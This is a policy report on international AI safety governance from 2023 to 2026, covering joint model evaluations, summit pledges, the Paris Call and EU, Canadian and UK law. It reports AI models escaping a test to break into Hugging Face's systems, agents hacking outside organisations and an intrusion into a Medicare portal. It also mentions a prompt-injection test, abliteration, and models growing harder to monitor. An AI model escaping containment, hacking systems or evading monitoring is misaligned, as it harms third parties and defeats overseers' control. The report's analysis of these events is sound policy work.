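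The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but still gave harmful help. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

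Canada's contribution shows how much judging the answers depends on local knowledge. Its staff translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that might be improper elsewhere was harmless there.

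A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents that could use tools. In a typical task, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send away the user's money. It passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models had average pass rates of only about 46 and 23 per cent. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. With only 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks. The automated judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, which suggests that agents are harder to grade than chatbots.

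In the British-led cybersecurity part of the exercise, one model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 per cent of the difficult tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped. Mythos Preview, by contrast, later kept improving with far larger computing budgets. Extra computing helps a model that is making progress but does little for one that is stuck, so testers need to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

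### Who ran the tests

The members did not share this work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) compares the published roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The United Kingdom led part of each exercise and ran models in each. France supplied a cybersecurity benchmark for the second exercise and ran its own variations in the third. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of them. It translated, marked answers and helped with the analysis, a role close to Kenya's.

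Adan and colleagues argue that members who contribute data or translations to someone else's test do not gain the ability to run one themselves. Canada's institute has little experience of testing frontier models, so it may have most needed practice in running the tests. Dividing the work is efficient, however, and the documents do not show whether Canada chose its part. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise.

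### The July 2026 guidance

According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the United Kingdom would publish best practice in July on evaluating models. The United Kingdom published it that month. The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES after a name change, completed its first guidance document as members met in Seoul.

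NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises organisations that test other companies' models to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to check that the test is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data. Testers should score every model the same way, but they may need to vary the instructions to find out what each model can do, and should record every such change. They should also compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. The joint exercises had shown the need for most of this advice.

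The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, agent testing, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and how to interpret the results. These include most of the work developers value AISI for. A new testing company would find the guidance helpful, but a frontier developer would probably learn little from it.

Three members published shorter papers alongside it. Singapore's covered testing whole products as well as the models inside them, and Canada's covered what testers should disclose. INESIA's advised testers with few resources to first ask which decision their results could change, and to start with cheap tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) dates from the Seoul meeting and describes INESIA's paper as already published, so INESIA had published work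 before its December release.

### American influence on the Network

Some evidence suggests that the Network follows American priorities. The United States founded it, and the members dropped "safety" from its name after Washington turned against the term. The July guidance builds mainly on a document from NIST, the US standards agency, and the cybersecurity part of the third exercise used an American version of its hardest test.

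The United States did not take part in that exercise, however. Singapore and the United Kingdom led it and had more influence than the United States over what the members tested. The July guidance also refers testers to British and Singaporean software and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Starting from an American document has a practical advantage, because most frontier developers are American and are more likely to follow methods that their own government recognises.

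The United States remained involved after the change of name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced an earlier list of agreed practices to an American audience. If the new name was needed to keep the United States in the group, the change was probably worthwhile, since methods that exclude the developers' home country would be much less useful. But membership gave the United Kingdom no right to test American models, and it did not stop the White House from putting a hold on AISI's early access two months after the Network completed its guidance. The joint exercises had avoided this problem by relying largely on open-weight models. The members now plan to agree on guidance for testing agents.

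## Summits and declarations, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

An AI summit brings heads of government and the chiefs of AI companies together for a day or two, and the host usually wants them to announce something. Between November 2023 and November 2026, Canada, the United Kingdom and France hosted or co-hosted six meetings at which leaders discussed AI. At one, in Seoul, developers promised to assess severe risks from their models and act on what they found. Later hosts dropped that promise, but France revived part of it in November 2026.

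### What a host controls

The government hosting a summit chooses its topic, the guests and what goes into the first draft of the declaration. Rishi Sunak's government focused the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on severe risks from frontier models, although many campaigners wanted more time spent on jobs and discrimination. It invited China over the objections of some Conservative politicians, but held part of the second day without Chinese officials.

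Drafting the declaration is the least visible of the host's powers. Before the summit, the host's officials circulate a text that already includes the subjects they want, and other governments propose changes. A government that wants to add a subject has to persuade the others to accept it.

The host of a summit cannot make other governments sign its declaration. Declarations that every government will accept tend to be vague, because more demanding ones lose signatures. Hosts can get around this by asking companies for a separate pledge, which other governments cannot veto.

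### Bletchley, Seoul and the promise to stop

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed. The governments agreed that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their models, but did not define what developers had to do.

The United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The signatories included Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as well as the largest American companies. Each promised to set thresholds, levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

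For instance, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards and check that they worked. If they did not, it would have to withhold the model. The companies also promised to publish a *safety framework* setting out their thresholds and procedures before the next summit, in France.

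### How many companies published frameworks

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and all twelve had signed in Seoul.

| Framework | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published afterwards, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
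| Not in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60 per cent) had published something within a few weeks of the deadline, which was set for the Paris summit. The total was still twelve at the end of 2025. The other eight include all three Chinese companies and Mistral, France's leading developer.

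The publication dates are good evidence that the deadline mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on 10 February. If the nine later companies had published at an even pace between the two summits, about one framework would have appeared each month.

Even so, METR and Anthropic had already developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Bletchley. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit. The European Union was also drafting a code under which companies would be asked for similar documents, so some of the other nine companies would have written one eventually. The Seoul summit very likely (about 90 per cent) led at least some of them to publish sooner. Without it, perhaps half of the nine would have had a framework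 by the end of 2025.

### How well companies kept their promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. SaferAI campaigns for stricter standards and may score harshly, but it is easy to check its main criticism, that hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Without such limits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop.

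Some companies were also slow to follow their own procedures. xAI promised to finish its draft framework within three months but took about six. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, then added one the following month. Google had done much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

Two leading developers have since loosened the promise they made in Seoul. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if the others carried on. Both arguments have some force, because a careful developer may simply lose ground to a careless one. But the Seoul promise made no exception for what competitors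 did, and it would have been useful precisely when commercial pressure was severe.

Some companies have also acted on their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and tighter controls on biological questions because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies changed their conduct at some sacrifice, but they had adopted their frameworks before Seoul, so the summit probably deserves little of the credit. The case for Seoul's influence would be stronger if one of the nine later companies had held back a model that crossed a threshold, but none has publicly reported doing so.

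### Paris in February 2025

France co-chaired the next summit with India and changed its subject, calling it the AI Action Summit rather than an AI Safety Summit, as the British had called theirs. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European investment plan.

The safety frameworks were due that week, but they had no prominent place in the programme. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, companies presented them in hotels around the city, at events the participants had hastily organised themselves. The first full International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The commentary describes risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised", and adds that even present-day harms received little attention. The companies had the same promises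 to account for as they would have had in London, but the host, which controlled the agenda, had set aside almost no time to examine them.

The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China and India, backed the final declaration, while BusinessCloud put the number at 60. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

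The British government's official explanation for refusing to sign, according to BusinessCloud, was that the declaration did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security". Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quote officials who said the country would sign only what was in its national interest. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Britain objected that the declaration was unclear about how global governance would work in practice and neglected national security. The commentary suggests that Britain may have been defending what Bletchley had begun.

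That reading fits Britain's continued spending on AISI and alignment research. But Britain, which had started the summits, also moved closer to the Trump administration by refusing to sign the third summit's statement and by renaming AISI that week. The government probably thought the statement was weak and also saw an advantage in not annoying Washington.

### From Kananaskis to Evian

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney hosted the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025. In a statement titled "AI for Prosperity", the leaders promised to help small businesses adopt AI, to use it more in government and to deal with its demand for energy. They added nothing to the Seoul promise, although Canada had opened its own AI safety institute seven months earlier.

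India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The American and British governments both endorsed its declaration, which was broad enough for them to accept. Leading developers also made new promises to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but a company could keep them and still release a model that exceeds its own risk threshold.

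France hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026. Brookings reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on making the internet safer for children. They wanted companies to design chatbots with a child's age in mind and to act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. Beyond child safety, they talked mainly about supply chains, computing infrastructure and how to share information on AI incidents. G7 ministers had updated the reporting scheme for the group's voluntary code, known as the Hiroshima process, only a month earlier, but the leaders did not mention the code in their texts. The code was less than three years old, which suggests that governments can quickly lose interest in a commitment once another country takes over as host.

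On 17 June the heads of three of the largest AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for a coalition led by the United States to set standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). France or Britain could still bring these companies to a meeting, but the companies had made clear that they most wanted the United States to organise it.

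### The Paris Call of November 2026

Frontier risk became a priority again in September 2026, when leaders of more than twenty countries published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France did not sign at the launch. The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI two days later. Macron then convened a meeting for 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains promises from both governments and companies.

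The signatories' first commitment is to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold testing methods, benchmarks and results. They see a role for the International Network in making methods comparable.

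The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks are known. They also promise to have a means of shutting a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it. Covering these stages is important because a model can do serious damage before any customer has access to it. Governments recognise the need for laws on who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The developers acknowledge the danger of *abliteration*, a technique for altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but do not say what they will do about it.

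The third commitment is to share warnings. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to tell each other promptly about serious cyberattacks, failures of control and early signs of either. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report severe risks without losing their jobs or being sued. The signatories agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for all this "would help".

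The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero and SaferAI.

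Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Amazon and xAI did not sign either. Only five of the twenty companies that had made the Seoul commitments signed, and none of the five is Chinese. Because the Call is meant for sharing warnings of dangers that cross borders, these gaps matter more than they would in a statement of values.

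The United Kingdom was not on the first list either, but by 10 November the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included it along with Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the number of governments to nine. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI without explanation. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham joined the meeting, offered AISI's expertise and described his plans for the G20, but does not mention the UK signing the declaration.

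The published texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas in which the participants want immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. The most likely reason is a late change to the draft, but companies would find verification the most intrusive item on the list, so there may have been a dispute over it.

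### What the Paris Call adds to Seoul

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies at first, then 20 | 6 governments and 10 companies at first |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | Have a means of shutting the model down |
| Warnings of incidents | Work towards sharing information | Share timely information on serious incidents |
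| Deadline | Frameworks due by the next summit | None |

The Paris Call covers more risks, and it is the first of these texts in which governments accept duties alongside developers. But it contains nothing as strict as developers' central duty in Seoul, which was to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement. The Call also sets no shared limits on risk.

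Several of the promises also have generous exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives one evaluator access for a week could reasonably claim that it doesn't need to change anything. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The most obvious such authority for Anthropic and OpenAI is American, and the US government did not sign.

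The Paris Call's most serious weakness may be its lack of deadlines. Four companies published their Seoul frameworks in the last eight days before they were due, but the Call sets no date for opening its repository or agreeing on a classification of incidents. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. It is too soon to judge compliance, but a first set of comparable evaluation results from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2027 would be good evidence that the Call had an effect. The chance of such results by then is perhaps one in three.

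### For and against declarations

Sceptics point out that a company can break a voluntary promise whenever keeping it goes against its interests. An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald after the Paris summit of 2025 compared AI with cars, which killed thousands of people before seat belts became compulsory in the 1960s. The record since Seoul largely supports the sceptics. Companies took the easy steps, such as publishing a document, but weakened or left undefined the harder commitment to stop.

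Critics also say that summits give governments an excuse to postpone laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek an international agreement before it introduces AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament. A sensible argument for this order is that a British law that developers disliked might lead them to release models in Britain later or not at all. But if the agreement takes years or never comes, Britain will be left without either an agreement or a domestic law.

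Defenders of summits argue that the meetings leave behind things others can use. They do not usually claim that a declaration can restrain a determined company. Sunak created a permanent safety institute in time for Bletchley, and the US government announced its own at the same summit. France launched INESIA ten days before world leaders arrived in Paris. Leaders need something to announce at a summit, so officials have to finish plans they might otherwise spend another year on. RUSI's *AI Safety Winter* commentary also defends the Paris summit, arguing that researchers at its side events presented real progress in managing risk, even as interest faded in the main hall.

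Public promises also help critics. The sixty British lawmakers who accused Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro could quote Google's own commitment rather than ask for a new one. California and the European Union have since written parts of the same idea into law, and requiring safety frameworks was easier once a dozen companies had already written one.

The summits' defenders are probably right about the effect on institutions and law, but the sceptics are right to doubt that companies act on declarations alone. Both sides can agree that a declaration's effect depends on the follow-up. The Seoul pledges worked best where they called for a specific document by a specific date, and worst where only the company could tell whether it had kept its word. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of a summit pledge. One may have done so privately, but it would have had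 good reason to mention it.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, after the Miami summit in December 2026. Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He hopes to conclude what he calls a "Manchester Compact".

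He set out four principles to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript:

- People must be able to control AI at every level, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps while working inside the companies.
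- Governments and developers should direct AI towards good uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The third goes further than the Paris Call if Burnham can keep the experts in it. Liam Byrne, the MP who raised the subject, asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, were themselves worried about the pace of development and thought governments needed to intervene, but he did not say that the companies would accept the principles.

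Carney has argued for something similar. At the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk". Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) lists his concerns as the economy, biological hazards, democracy and human dignity. He proposed common ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, and EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that Canada, in its account of the talks, promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable. Carney's warning did not fill the gap in governance, but his raising the subject with Xi is useful to a British host who needs China's agreement.

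The American government is a much greater obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that before the Miami summit it planned to press G20 members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. In September Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this position even with Xi's. However, Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes an administration whose officials are divided over AI policy but still want other countries to follow their lead. Burnham made a point of attributing the word "guardrails" to Trump, presumably to make the idea easier to accept in Washington.

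Enikos, a Greek news site relaying an analysis by Politico, reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because in 2009 the banks had already failed, the American government wanted joint action, and the G20 set up a new body, the Financial Stability Board, to coordinate rules. Burnham is seeking agreement before a comparable disaster, and the American government opposes that kind of body. Politico also found disagreement within his government.

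Britain's modest first task is to secure agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, starting from AISI's proposals. The G20 leaders will not meet under Burnham until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times.

Companies may find other British promises easier to sign in the meantime. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited the companies to Scotland. The King's invitation led to an agreement that included Google, which had stayed off the first lists for Macron's Paris Call. Google's agreement to these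 principles does not mean it would let independent experts work inside its laboratories.

The G20 seems likely, at perhaps 70 per cent, to endorse human control and openness about risks in a 2027 statement, because few governments would want to oppose either in public. The chance that the United States and China both accept independent inspection of their developers by then is probably below 10 per cent.

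## Law and access to markets

A government can't order a foreign company to change how it trains a model, but it can bar the company from selling the model to residents until it meets certain conditions, which may include assessing the model's risks, letting outsiders test it and reporting serious incidents. A company that breaks these conditions risks a fine or the loss of the market, rather than only the embarrassment of breaking a summit pledge. A company may also choose not to sell in that market if it decides that complying is too much trouble.

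### Why the size of the market matters

Suppose a jurisdiction's rules cost a developer $100 million a year to follow, and the developer makes a yearly profit of $2 per resident, before that cost, wherever it operates. It would earn $900 million a year in the EU, which has about 450 million people, $140 million in the United Kingdom and $83 million in Canada. The developer would comply in the EU and the United Kingdom and leave Canada. If the rules cost $200 million a year, only the EU could impose them without losing the developer.

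In 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta blocked news for Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram. Google threatened to do the same but then agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Access to a market of Canada's size therefore gives a government some leverage, but not over every company.

The United States can also use trade to put pressure on countries that adopt such rules. In June 2025 Canada withdrew its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

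France has about as many people as the United Kingdom, but as a member of the EU it helps write rules for the whole EU market. The United Kingdom gave up its vote on those rules when it left the EU in 2020. France is still just one of 27 member governments, and only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, provide information to companies that build products on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

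Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although the developer can argue otherwise. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

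The Act does not define an adequate test or risk assessment, so the Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against severe risks. Under the code's safety chapter, developers assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no suitable evaluator is available.

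The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which Article 55 does not. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and up to fifteen for other harms.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere had all signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, even for signatories. Only an official European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

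Bengio, a Canadian scientist, had more direct influence over binding rules through his work on the code than Canada has had through any of its own laws. The Commission could have found another capable chair, so his own effect was probably on the details.

### France's attempt to soften the Act

France had tried to keep most of these duties out of the Act. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. They wanted binding law to cover particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, rather than the models themselves.

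The French government feared that strict rules would hold back European start-ups trying to catch up with much richer American companies. That December, Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The concern was reasonable, because a fixed cost that was negligible for Google could be a serious burden for Mistral, which was less than a year old.

Critics thought Mistral had too much influence over the government's position. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder and campaigned against the draft rules. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the committee that advised the government on generative AI. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the Act, accused Mistral of defending its business instead of the public interest. When Microsoft announced a €15 million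 investment in Mistral in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament concluded that the campaign for a European champion had also benefited a large American company. But the investment amounted to less than 1 per cent of Mistral's value, and French governments had supported national champions long before Mistral existed.

The final Act kept binding duties for models but reserved the strictest for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold hardly any model had reached by then. It also gave codes of practice a large role. French pressure to weaken the Act probably contributed to both outcomes, and it is the clearest case of France influencing the law on frontier models. However, Spain, which was chairing the talks, had proposed separate tiers of duties before the three governments intervened.

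Mistral was outside the stricter tier only briefly. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. In July 2025 Mensch and dozens of other European executives asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate would be about $2 billion.

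The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before that month as "very cooperative". In the new requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documents, and it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

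By then the office had a serious case to examine. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

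Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model even if it attacks a real company. The Commission could reply that an attack on real systems is no longer just research, or that the incident shows weaknesses in how the company manages the risks of models it already sells. If the exemption does apply, the Act is weakest before release, when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

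The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had apparently not fined a frontier developer or restricted a model under these powers.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. However, the AI Office can demand access to a model, which AISI cannot, and it has hired METR to support its work on loss of control. In November, three advocacy groups noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and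 urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Canada's failed law

In June 2022, before the EU had finished its own AI legislation, Canada's industry minister introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a major reform of privacy law. The Act would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations, so members of Parliament had to debate the law without knowing whom it would cover. The government had consulted few outsiders beforehand, and it planned to have the industry department, which also promotes AI, enforce the Act.

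ChatGPT appeared five months later. In late 2023 the minister proposed long amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems, so a committee already struggling with privacy reform also had to consider a substantially different AI law. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. A separate AI bill with a clear scope might well have passed before then.

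Mark Carney's government did not revive it. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in June 2025 that Canada should put less weight on warnings and regulation. Canada still has narrower measures, including a federal directive on automated decisions by government departments and a Quebec privacy law that gives people some rights when a company makes a decision about them entirely by computer. Neither requires a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

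Canada has had a voluntary code for advanced models since September 2023. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies turn research into products. The National Research Council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, so Canada is becoming better able to find problems but has no new power to make developers fix them.

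### The British law that has not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim. Ministers planned to make the companies' voluntary testing promises binding and to give AISI a legal basis, but they delayed the bill several times. By autumn 2026, Andy Burnham's government wanted an international agreement before legislating.

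Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called in September for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but it also found that the law did not target the companies that build AI systems and that these companies could too easily pass liability to their customers.

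In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. For instance, the government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt a release. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and there are too few controls on models they use only internally. The EU already has powers or duties that address at least the first three gaps, but it has barely used them.

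The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, would update security duties for essential services, data centres and large suppliers of IT services, and would require organisations to give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. On 12 October the government said it would explore changing the bill to cover AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The changes could include reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and protecting hospitals and utilities from systems that evade human oversight. Near misses are particularly worth reporting because they reveal a fault before it causes harm, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

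The UK government promised only to consider the amendments, although Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, presents them as settled. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. Companies would also have to notice incidents in time, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to come to light.

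The bill is a poor substitute for the promised law because it mainly binds the organisations that AI might harm. If an AI agent disrupts a hospital, the hospital may have to report it within a day. The agent's developer has no such duty unless ministers extend the bill or a regulator treats the developer as a critical supplier.

In a speech given the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833. For AI, Britain has created the inspectorate before the laws.

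### Developers ask for binding rules

Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared before the business committee on 13 October, according to the witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee had told the companies to expect questions on whether testing before release and reporting serious incidents should be compulsory.

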